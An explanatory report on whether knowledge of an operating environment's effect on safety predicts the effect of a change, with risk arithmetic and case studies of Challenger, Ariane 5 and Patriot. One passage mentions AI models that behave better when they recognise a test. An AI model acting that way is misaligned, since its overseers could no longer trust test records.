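# How well the effect of an operating environment on system safety is understood, and whether it predicts what a change of environment will do

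## What it means to know how an environment affects safety

A system's operating environment is everything outside it that affects whether it does harm. For a car, that means the weather, road surface, other traffic and pedestrians. For a hospital's risk score, it means the patients, the laboratory that analyses their blood and the doctors who read the score. For a piece of software, it means the inputs it receives and the other machines it can reach. The environment also includes how long and at what scale the system is used. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that a system running for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its specification and meet unfamiliar conditions.

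People collect a safety record under one set of conditions and then rely on it under another. A manufacturer tests a car in a desert city and sells it in a rainy one, or a hospital buys a model trained on another hospital's patient data. Whether the old record is useful in the new setting depends on how well people understand what the original conditions contributed to it.

### Safety in a stated environment

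The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, killed patients with overdoses. Some of its software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where the same code had done no harm. According to Leveson's book *Safeware*, the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, while the Therac-25 relied more on software for those functions. So whether the code was safe depended on which machine it ran in. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on a later book by Leveson, quotes her statement that "safety is a system property, not a component property." Whether a machine is safe depends, in turn, on the clinic, road or network around it.

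Makers of automated vehicles describe the environment in an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. An airport shuttle's ODD, for example, might be fixed roads between the terminal and the car parks, in daylight. The term has other meanings, and Osborne and Hawkins collected six in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. One covers everything a vehicle can meet on the road, so it excludes nothing. Another is the domain over which the vehicle can operate safely, which makes every vehicle safe inside its ODD by definition. The designers' definition avoids both problems because it records the conditions they intended, and a shuttle can hit somebody while operating within those conditions.

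The ODD describes the conditions a system is intended for. The range of the record is the set of conditions for which there is experience or test data, and it can be much narrower. For example, the shuttle's designers may have included frost in its ODD although nobody has yet run the shuttle in frost. Experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand early in development, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which proposes deriving them from data instead. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes also using ODDs for general AI systems, whose assessors mostly audit general properties without specifying the conditions of use.

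A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The shuttle's operator might argue that it can stop for any pedestrian on its route in dry or wet weather, and attach the brake tests, the sensor tests and the log of trial runs. According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, the developer must justify the claim that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context. For road vehicles, Hawkins writes in *Defining the operating environment* that the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver.

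### Exposure and conditional risk

Two quantities connect an environment to a safety record. Exposure, $p(e)$, is the share of use that takes place under condition $e$. Conditional risk, $r(e)$, is the rate of harm under that condition. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover all use, the overall risk is

$$R=\sum_e p(e)\,r(e)$$

Suppose a fleet of cars drives 90% of its distance on dry roads, where it has 1 crash per million km, and 10% on wet roads, where it has 4. Then its overall crash rate is $R = 0.9\times1 + 0.1\times4 = 1.3$ crashes per million km.

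The formula is true by arithmetic for any past record, however the record is divided into conditions. Using it to predict requires assuming that certain terms will stay the same. An environment can change in three ways, and which terms stay the same depends on the way it changes.

The first case is a new mix of known conditions. The fleet moves to a rainier city, where it does 60% of its driving on dry roads and 40% on wet ones. If the two conditional risks carry over, $R = 0.6\times1 + 0.4\times4 = 2.2$. The crash rate rises 69%, from 1.3 to 2.2, although neither the cars nor any type of road has become more dangerous. Someone who knew only the total of 1.3 could not have predicted this rise and would probably look for a fault in the cars. Knowing the two risks also shows that $R$ must stay between 1 and 4 for any mix, a bound that becomes useful with real robotaxi data.

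A change in the risk within a condition is harder to foresee. If the new city's roads drain poorly and a wet kilometre there carries a risk of 7, then $R = 0.6\times1 + 0.4\times7 = 3.4$, and the calculation that gave 2.2 was wrong even though its exposures were right. Often such a change comes from a new mix of finer conditions. "Wet" might cover drizzle, with a risk of 2, and downpours, with a risk of 12. If 80% of the old city's wet driving took place in drizzle, the average was 4. If the new city's wet driving is half drizzle and half downpour, the average is 7, even though the risks in drizzle and in downpours haven't changed. How stable a conditional risk looks therefore depends on how finely the conditions are divided.

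Then there is the condition never met before. Go back to the 60/40 city with the original risks, and let 1% of driving move from dry roads to snow, which the fleet has never seen. Now

$$R = 0.59\times1 + 0.40\times4 + 0.01\,r(\text{snow}) = 2.19 + 0.01\,r(\text{snow})$$

If the risk in snow can be anything from 0 to 100, $R$ lies between about 2.2 and 3.2. More driving in dry and wet conditions will not narrow that interval, because it provides no data on snow. The upper limit of 100 is also an assumption. The old record does not rule out a risk of 300, which would put $R$ at about 5.2.

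Snow here adds harm in proportion to its share of driving, so one can also limit that harm without knowing $r(\text{snow})$, by keeping the share small. An ODD that excludes snow sets $p(\text{snow})$ to zero and makes $r(\text{snow})$ irrelevant, provided that the car can tell when it is snowing and has somewhere safe to stop.

### The same split in prediction models

Statisticians who work on prediction models use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the resulting loss of performance in nearly the same way as the driving example. Their running example is a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. When trained on data from West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there and 61%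 in Maryland.

Write $P$ for the old population, $Q$ for the new one, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's average error on people with characteristics $x$ in each. The obvious move is to compare $R_P$ with $R_Q$. But that is possible only for kinds of people who live in both states, so Cai and colleagues construct a shared population $S$ that gives most weight to those people. (They train a second model to guess which state a person comes from, and give the most weight to people it cannot place with confidence.) The increase in error is then a sum of three differences:

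$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model already did badly on in West Virginia. The middle term is large if the same kind of person has a different chance of being employed in the two states. The last bracket is large if Maryland has many people of kinds that were rare or absent in West Virginia and the model does badly on them.

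Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. A developer can reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland, collect new Maryland data and look for better variables, or run a survey aimed at the missing groups. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the border between the first and last brackets is somewhat arbitrary. It is similarly arbitrary whether a fleet with one snowy afternoon in its record counts as having driven in snow.

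An analyst can estimate the first bracket before any Maryland outcomes are known, because it requires only outcomes from West Virginia and the characteristics of people in Maryland. The other two brackets contain $R_Q$, which can't be estimated without Maryland outcomes, so the method can explain those parts of the loss after a drop has happened but can't forecast them.

### Why a past association can fail

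Suppose the fleet's analysts had sorted its kilometres by headlight use instead of weather and found the same numbers as in the first example: 1 crash per million km with the lights off and 4 with them on, with the lights on for 10% of the distance. $R$ is again 1.3. If a new rule requires headlights at all times, exposure to "lights on" rises to 100% and the formula predicts a crash rate of 4 per million km. That prediction is not credible, because darkness and rain caused both the headlight use and the crashes. This hidden common cause is easy to spot only because the reader already knows why drivers use headlights, which the table of crash rates doesn't show.

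Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work through a case in which common sense helps less. A trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in every age group, and somebody wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, one weights the Los Angeles effects by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

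Here $do(x)$ means that the experimenter sets the treatment, $z$ is age, and the star marks New York. This is the same formula as the exposure formula, with ages in place of conditions. Pearl and Bareinboim trace it to the "standardization" that demographers have used for a century.

Next they suppose that nobody recorded age, and that the trial grouped people by language skill, which is correlated with age but has no influence of its own on treatment or outcome. The two cities differ in language skill. New Yorkers may be just as old as Angelenos but learn the language younger, in which case the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged and reweighting it would introduce an error. Or New Yorkers may be older, in which case the unadjusted result may be wrong. Data on treatment, outcome and language skill fit both explanations equally well, so a larger sample would not show which is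 right. Justifying the transfer, they write, "requires knowledge of the mechanisms" that made the populations differ.

Predictions can also fail because people adapt. Drivers slow down in the rain, so the wet-road risk of 4 is the risk at the speeds drivers choose on wet roads. If their tyres had better grip, some would drive faster and lose part of the safety gain. A good record may also depend on people stepping in to prevent accidents. Osborne and Hawkins observe that traditional systems rely for their safety on a human who oversees the operation and responds to unexpected events. If an operator removes that human, the conditional risks measured with the human present no longer apply. With AI models, the test itself may affect behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then being in a test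 is itself a condition, and a record made up of tests may include no exposure to any other condition.

A mechanism is an account of why a condition changes the risk, good enough to predict what happens at values not yet observed. Established physics provides part of this account for snow. After the brakes are applied, a car at speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2\mu g)$ before it stops, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, this distance is about 14 m with a coefficient of 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, and about 49 m with a coefficient of 0.2, a plausible figure for packed snow. To stop within 14 m on the snow, the car would have to slow to about 27 km/h before braking.

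All of this can be worked out without driving in snow. It makes the bottom of the 0-to-100 range very hard to believe for a car that keeps its usual speed and distance. It does not give $r(\text{snow})$, because crashes also depend on the gaps the car keeps, on other drivers and on whether snow covers the sensors. The engineers also learn from it what to measure. Osborne and Hawkins make the same point about rain, arguing that a vehicle needs to monitor for loss of friction or an obscured sensor, and that rainfall is only one cause of each.

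### Four questions

The cases ahead range from a rocket launch in cold weather to AI agents whose supposedly sealed test had live connections to real systems. This report assesses them using four questions, which do not come from any standard.

1. Did anyone list the factor that mattered?
2. Did anyone measure its effect over the relevant range?
3. Did anyone know its mechanism?
4. Did anyone write down a prediction and check it?

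A factor counts as listed if a document from before the change names it precisely enough for somebody to act on it. The entry can still be at the wrong level of description. For example, "rain" doesn't cover a burst water main, which leaves the same film of water on the road. A long list doesn't prove much either, because an analyst who writes down every conceivable object and texture can't tell which of them matter. It may also be incomplete, and Hawkins says that nobody would claim the published lists for road vehicles are guaranteed to be complete.

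The effect of an environment on safety has been measured when there is a rate of harm, with the amount of exposure behind it, under the conditions the system will meet. The most common mistake is relying on too little exposure. If a fleet drives 100,000 km in snow without a crash, its risk could still be up to 30 crashes per million km at 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the exposure. Averages can also hide a group that fares badly. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for subgroups with a large drop in performance, after an expert has set the smallest group and the smallest drop worth finding. In medicine, the standard remedy for narrow evidence is external validation, which means testing a model at a site or on a population not used to build it. A good result adds evidence from only one more site, and the next hospital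 may differ from both.

A mechanism counts as known if somebody could have used it, before the change, to calculate or at least bound the risk in conditions outside the record. Even a convincing explanation does not qualify if it appears only after an accident, because in hindsight people pick out the one chain of causes that led to harm from the many that could have. A correct mechanism may also be only one of several that affect safety. Engineers who understood friction perfectly, and slowed their cars to suit, could still have a car crash because snow covered its camera.

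Analysts need to make a prediction before the change, state a quantity and a range that the result could fall outside, and compare the prediction with the result afterwards. A range of 0 to 100 is nearly useless because almost any result would fall within it. Even an exact match can be an accident. Suppose the analysts predict 2.2 for the rainy city and the fleet records 2.2, but the dry risk has doubled to 2 and the wet risk has fallen to 2.5 ($0.6\times2+0.4\times2.5=2.2$). Both parts of the prediction were wrong, and the errors cancelled. They will stop cancelling when the mix of conditions changes again, so the comparison has to cover each condition as well as the total.

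## The Challenger launch and O-ring damage in cold weather

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed a joint design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature. The joints were colder that morning than at any earlier launch, so the cold was a new condition, like the snow in the driving example.

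### What people knew the night before

Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, made the boosters in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, ran around every joint between segments, and putty on the inner side shielded them from the heat. Each booster had three of these "field joints", so a shuttle had six.

At ignition, the pressure inside the motor bent the joint, and the gap the O-rings had to close widened by up to about 0.03 inches within 600 milliseconds. Squeezed rubber springs back into shape and can follow a widening gap, but cold rubber springs back slowly. The gas also pushes the ring into the gap if it gets behind the ring early enough. If the ring is late, hot gas passes it and burns it on the way, a leak that engineers call blow-by. A jet of gas can also erode a ring that has already sealed.

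The coldest earlier launch was flight 51-C in January 1985, with joints at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had passed the first O-ring in two of its field joints, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the grease behind those rings as black as coal. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the rate at which a joint opens. The ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

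On 27 January 1986, the forecast air temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Statisticians who later studied the case use 31°F (about −1°C) for the joints, and the Commission estimated that the coldest point of the joint that failed was at 28°F, give or take 5°F. On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. According to testimony before the Commission, somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he replied that he couldn't. Somebody else pointed out that flight 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75°F, so cold could hardly be the explanation. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

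### The flights without damage

The Commission found that the managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings. Seven flights had such damage in their field joints, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and the warmest of these flights each had two damaged joints and the others had one, so the seven flights alone show no obvious trend.

A list of flights with O-ring damage isn't enough to calculate the rate of damage, because that also requires counting the flights without damage. The shuttle had flown 24 times, and NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights.

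| Joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

The Commission counts 3 damaged flights out of 20 warm ones, which seems to include the flight whose boosters sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

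Another possible explanation for the damage was a change in how the seals were tested. Technicians checked them before launch by pumping air between the two rings, and early in 1984 they raised the pressure of this check on the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure tended to blow holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. All four cold flights came after the change, but so did eleven warm ones checked at the same pressure. Damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the warm ones, a difference that chance alone would produce about 1 time in 90.

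Four flights are too few to support the Commission's claim that damage below 65°F was "almost a certainty". All four had damage, but by the usual 95% standard, that result is compatible with any true damage rate above 47%. Damage also occurred in warm weather, with 9 of the 19 warm flights showing erosion, soot or heating in the nozzle joints, which had a different design.

### A regression on temperature

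Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, worked out what a statistician could have calculated before the launch. Their data were the 23 flights with six field joints each, 138 joints in all, of which nine had damage. They assumed that every joint on a flight has the same probability $p$ of damage, independently of the others, and that $p$ depends on the joint temperature $t$ in this way:

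$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. This form, called logistic regression, keeps $p$ between 0 and 1 at every temperature. The best fit has $a=5.085$ and $b=-0.1156$, so each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12, and ten degrees of cooling multiplies them by about 3.2. Dalal and colleagues also tried the leak-check pressure as a second variable and found that it added little.

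At 60°F the right side is $5.085-0.1156\times60=-1.85$, which gives $p=0.14$, or an expected 0.8 damaged joints out of six. At 31°F it is $1.50$, which gives $p=0.82$, or an expected 4.9 damaged joints. The 95% confidence interval for $p$, from the standard formula for such a fit, is 0.07 to 0.26 at 60°F and 0.16 to 0.99 at 31°F. The 31°F interval corresponds to between about one and six damaged joints.

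All the earlier flights with O-ring damage had landed safely, so Dalal and colleagues had to estimate how likely damage was to lead to catastrophic failure. They multiplied the probabilities of a chain of events in a joint: the first ring erodes, gas blows past it, the second ring erodes, and the second ring fails. For the shuttle as a whole, they estimated a probability of catastrophic failure of at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. If the six joints are alike and independent, 13% for the shuttle corresponds to 2.3% for each joint.

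The estimate is least reliable for the later steps in that sequence. Before 1986, gas had blown past an eroded first ring in only two field joints, both on flight 51-C, and no second ring in a field joint had eroded. The closest case was a nozzle joint on flight 51-B in April 1985, where the first ring never sealed and the second eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Dalal and colleagues therefore gave a distribution for the probability at 31°F rather than a single figure, with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

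Before the accident, NASA had disliked this kind of statistical analysis. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), "Statistics don't count for anything." After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which advised NASA on ranking possible failures, used the O-rings as its example of trend analysis.

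### Twenty-two degrees below the data

The flights took place at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F, so the prediction for 31°F lies 22 degrees below their range. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation". Michael Lavine had objected to it in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991), a journal exchange with Dalal and Hoadley, arguing that the flight data cannot determine what happens at 31°F because curves that are alike from 53°F upwards can differ completely there.

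The prediction for 31°F depends heavily on the choice of model. A simpler model assumes one constant risk of damage below 65°F and another above it. Five of the 24 joints on cold flights had damage (21%), as did 4 of the 114 on warm flights (3.5%). This model predicts 1.25 damaged joints at 31°F, whereas the logistic curve predicts 4.9. It also fits the 23 flights slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −29.6 against −30.2, though it has an unfair advantage because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. The flights are even consistent with a third curve, on which damage peaks at 53°F and vanishes at 31°F, although such a curve would be peculiar. The interval of 0.16 to 0.99 does not account for these differences because its calculation assumes that the logistic curve is correct.

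Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground with joints at 40, 45, 49 and 52°F, and none of their field joints showed damage. With three field joints per motor, the probability of that result under the logistic curve is about 1 in 1,200. Either the curve is too steep or the ground firings were unlike flights, and the way the ground motors were assembled is a good reason to believe the second. They were assembled horizontally, and technicians then smoothed the putty by hand, which may have removed the holes through which gas reached the rings in flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, still counted these firings as evidence in favor of launching.

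The physics of rubber does rule out the peculiar third curve. A colder ring springs back more slowly, so the risk at 31°F should be no lower than at 53 to 63°F. With that single assumption, the crude model's 21% per joint becomes a floor, and the chance of damage to at least one of the six joints is at least 75%. (The floor is itself uncertain. Five damaged joints out of 24 are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 42%.)

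The tests available that night conflicted on how far the risk exceeded the minimum. Taken literally, Thiokol's test with the metal plates predicted leaks even on warm days, because the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and the joint opens in 0.6 seconds. Most warm flights sealed without trouble because gas pressure, which the plates did not reproduce, does most of the sealing. Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which gas pressure had made a full-size ring seal, but these used a test device rather than a real joint.

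The Commission describes experiments after the accident that largely explained the conflict. When the gap between the metal parts started at 0.020 inches, rings usually sealed even at 25°F. When it started at 0.004 inches, they failed at 25°F, were unreliable at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently without leakage only at 55°F. A very tight joint squashes the ring until it fills its groove, so the gas can't get behind it to push it into place. A cold ring then stays squashed as the gap opens, instead of recovering its shape as a warm one does. The joint that failed probably had an average gap of 0.004 inches.

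So the effect of cold depended heavily on how tight the joint was, which the regression leaves out. The fitted curve averages over tight and loose joints, much as "wet roads" averaged over drizzle and downpours. The physics and flight data were enough to say confidently that cold would make damage more likely, but not to determine the probability of losing the shuttle.

### What the engineers could have shown

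Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of statistics, put part of the blame on the engineers' charts, which arranged the O-ring damage by launch date. Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* reproduces his alternative, which puts temperature on the horizontal axis and makes the cold flights stand out. Tog, in *Tog on Software Design*, is certain that this one slide would have saved the crew.

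Boisjoly, Wade Robison and two others replied to Tufte, first in the lecture *Representation and Misrepresentation* (1996) and then in a journal. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) argue that Tufte's chart uses temperatures the engineers did not have that night, mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and plots the wrong kind of damage.

The most interesting complaint is about the kind of damage. Boisjoly feared blow-by more than erosion, because a ring that erodes may still have sealed the joint. Field joints had suffered blow-by on only two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. A chart of blow-by alone would have had one mark in the cold and one in the warm, and Boisjoly met this objection on the telephone. He answered with photographs showing that the soot on 51-C was blacker and covered more of the joint than on 61-A. The strong pattern in the table above comes mainly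 from erosion, which had damaged field joints on 3 of the 4 cold flights and 2 of the 19 warm ones. Using erosion as a warning of blow-by is defensible, since both begin with hot gas reaching the ring, but somebody had to make and defend that choice that evening.

Tufte is right that a count including the undamaged flights would have answered the 61-A objection better than photographs did, but it is doubtful that the count would have stopped the launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that the company normally had to show NASA that a motor was ready, but that evening its people were trying to prove that it would fail. A chart of past damage could not have proved that. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that even a proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them didn't.

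### Predicting a failure and certifying a launch

*Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, summarises the Commission's view by saying that managers had "failed to prevent a predictable accident". The word "predictable" conflates what someone could have forecast with what anyone was entitled to call safe.

O-ring damage was predictable, and so was a higher risk than usual. But a well-informed analyst would not have expected the loss of the shuttle, because even if the chance of loss was 16%, a safe flight was more likely.

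Calling the launch safe required evidence that the risk at about 31°F was acceptably low, and nobody had it. Thiokol's managers cited tests in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but those tests were done at ordinary temperatures. NASA's George Hardy relied on the second ring to catch any gas that passed the first, although NASA had classified the joint since December 1982 as one without a dependable backup. The case against launching would have been just as good if the true probability of disaster had later turned out to be 1%, because nobody could have known that on 27 January either. The engineers argued from this lack of evidence, and Lund said that they did not know how far below 53°F they could go.

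Mulloy made the serious objection that a 53°F limit might rule out launches until April and was a new rule invented on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. A programme that flies only in conditions it has already flown in needs ground tests to learn what happens outside them. Thiokol's August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters had recommended more small-scale hot and cold tests, and the experiments that finally distinguished tight joints from loose ones could be done without a crew.

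### The four questions

In February 1985 Thiokol had written that low temperature "enhanced probability of blow-by", but the rules for deciding on a launch set no limit for joint temperature. The 40°F minimum that Mulloy cited the night before the launch applied to the average temperature of the propellant, a large insulated mass that hardly cools overnight. On launch day the propellant was at 57°F, well above the minimum, while the coldest part of the seal was near 28°F.

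Before the Challenger launch, engineers had measured the effect of temperature on O-ring damage in flights at 53 to 81°F, but only four of those flights were below 65°F. Ground firings went as low as 40°F, with putty smoothed by hand. At the launch temperature, engineers had two tests of an O-ring outside its joint and no measured rate of damage.

The engineers knew that cold raised the risk of O-ring damage and could explain why, but they didn't know the combined effect of a tight joint and a cold O-ring. Without that, nobody could have calculated the risk at 31°F or put a useful upper bound on it.

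No one wrote down a prediction that an outcome could have contradicted. Thiokol stated in February 1985 that the next flight "could exhibit same behavior", which was compatible with any outcome. That flight took off at 67°F, and its field joints were undamaged. The recommendation not to launch below 53°F set a limit but didn't predict what would happen below it. Three years after the accident, Dalal and colleagues estimated 4.9 damaged joints for the Challenger launch, but this can't be checked because the Commission does not know whether any joints other than the one that failed were damaged that morning.

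## Ariane 5: reused software on a new flight path

On the night before the Challenger launch, nobody knew enough to calculate the risk at 31°F. Ten years later, the first Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a change whose effect engineers could have calculated, and the calculation would have given a yes or no answer.

The rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, carrying four research satellites and no crew. After about 37 seconds it veered off course, broke up and exploded. Part of its guidance software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but Ariane 5 followed a new flight path.

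### From one number to the loss of the rocket

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. It sends the results to the main computer, which steers the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Before launch, each unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. The software for this step, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place, so its results are meaningless once the rocket moves. On Ariane 5 it still ran until 47 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. It did so because of Ariane 4's countdown, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). If controllers halted that countdown in its last nine seconds,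 a fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. Keeping the alignment software running let them restart quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, and the Board presumes that people thought it unwise to change code that worked.

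One of the values the alignment software calculates is the horizontal bias, or BH, which is related to the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software produced BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that holds only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The Board reconstructed what followed, with times counted from the ignition command:

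1. At 36.7 seconds, BH in the standby unit exceeded the largest number the integer could hold. The conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down its processor.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
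4. At about 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment software would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the first error.

The same unprotected conversion flew on Ariane 4 without causing a failure. In the first 40 seconds of flight, that rocket could not gain enough horizontal velocity to bring BH to the limit, and some margin remained. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. More successful Ariane 4 flights would therefore have added no evidence about BH on Ariane 5, because BH would never have risen as high.

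### The calculation nobody made

A rough check takes one line. Suppose that BH grows in proportion to horizontal velocity (the Board says only that the two are related). At the same moment after lift-off, BH on Ariane 5 would then be five times its value on Ariane 4, and it fits into the integer only if

$$5\times BH_{\text{Ariane 4}}\le 32{,}767,\quad\text{so}\quad BH_{\text{Ariane 4}}\le 6{,}553$$

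If BH had peaked at half the limit on Ariane 4, engineers could reasonably have called that a large margin, but the same software would have produced a value two and a half times the limit on Ariane 5.

To find the real value, someone had to run the software with the planned trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran it with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The planned trajectory should have revealed the failure almost as well, because the rocket had flown normally for the first 36 seconds. The Board says a ground test would also have exposed the problem, with the unit on a turntable and receiving simulated accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight.

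The engineers had examined every operation in the unit's software that could cause an error, and had found seven variables whose conversion to an integer might overflow. Protecting a conversion takes some processing, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so they protected only four of the variables. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three against trajectory data.

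The partners in the project had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, for reasons the Board does not give. The supplier tested the unit against those requirements, so no test used Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The tests were rigorous, and in other respects they went beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. Sommerville (2000) adds in *Ariane 5 launcher failure* that Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function in flight, so no requirement covered it and nobody had a reason to test it.

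The project had a second opportunity to find the error when it simulated complete flights on the ground with much of the real equipment connected. It had planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models, which did not reproduce the error. Its reasons included the limited precision of the artificial test signals and the difficulty of making real equipment fail on demand. It also considered the units already qualified by their own tests. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but said that a system test should show whether the whole system works in its particular application.

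Gérard Le Lann, a French computer scientist, disagrees with the Board about what kind of mistake this was. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* attributes the failure to the way the project captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment, and to the design of the onboard computing system, rather than to errors in specifying or designing software. In *The Ariane Flight Failure*, Le Lann writes that it is inappropriate to blame the software engineers. He has a good case on the trajectory, because the supplier couldn't test for a flight path that its customers had left out. The unprotected conversion is harder to excuse, since the people who decided against protecting it knew that it could overflow.

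### Why the second unit gave no protection

A spare unit helps when the two units fail independently. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, both would fail on one flight in a million. But the two Ariane units ran the same software and sensed the same movement, so a value that stopped one would also stop the other. Similarly, Challenger's second O-ring was a weak backup because it was in the same cold joint as the first.

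The required response to the error made its effects worse. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error, and restarting a unit in flight is not useful because its orientation is too hard to recalculate. Shutting down makes sense when a unit's hardware has failed and a spare is working. The Board attributed the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. On flight 501, the rule shut down two working units because of an error in a value the rocket did not need. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and that alignment stop at lift-off.

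### Running time at Dhahran

For the Patriot, an American air-defence system, the changed condition was how long it ran. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), says the designers had expected the system to operate for a few hours at one site, but the battery had been running for over 100 hours. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the stored value was too small by one part in $2^{20}$, or about a millionth. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was $360{,}000\times2^{-20}\approx0.343$ seconds. A Scud at 3,750 miles per hour travels about 575 m in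 that time. (GAO gives 687 m, which implies a faster missile.) Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so an equal error in both times would almost cancel. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) explains that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate conversion but missed some of the half-dozen places that needed it, so the computer subtracted a time with the error from a time without it.

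Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the area where the radar looked for its target had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The system loses the target when the shift reaches 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was $8\times50/20=20$ hours. Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and had the software corrected, but they did not work out this limit, because they assumed that other users were not running the system continuously for 8 hours or more. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Even a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at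 all.

### Tracing assumptions and rechecking them

Change impact analysis means assessing the consequences of a change before making it. Two widely used standards for functional safety, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, require it, as *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes. For a change of environment, it can work as follows:

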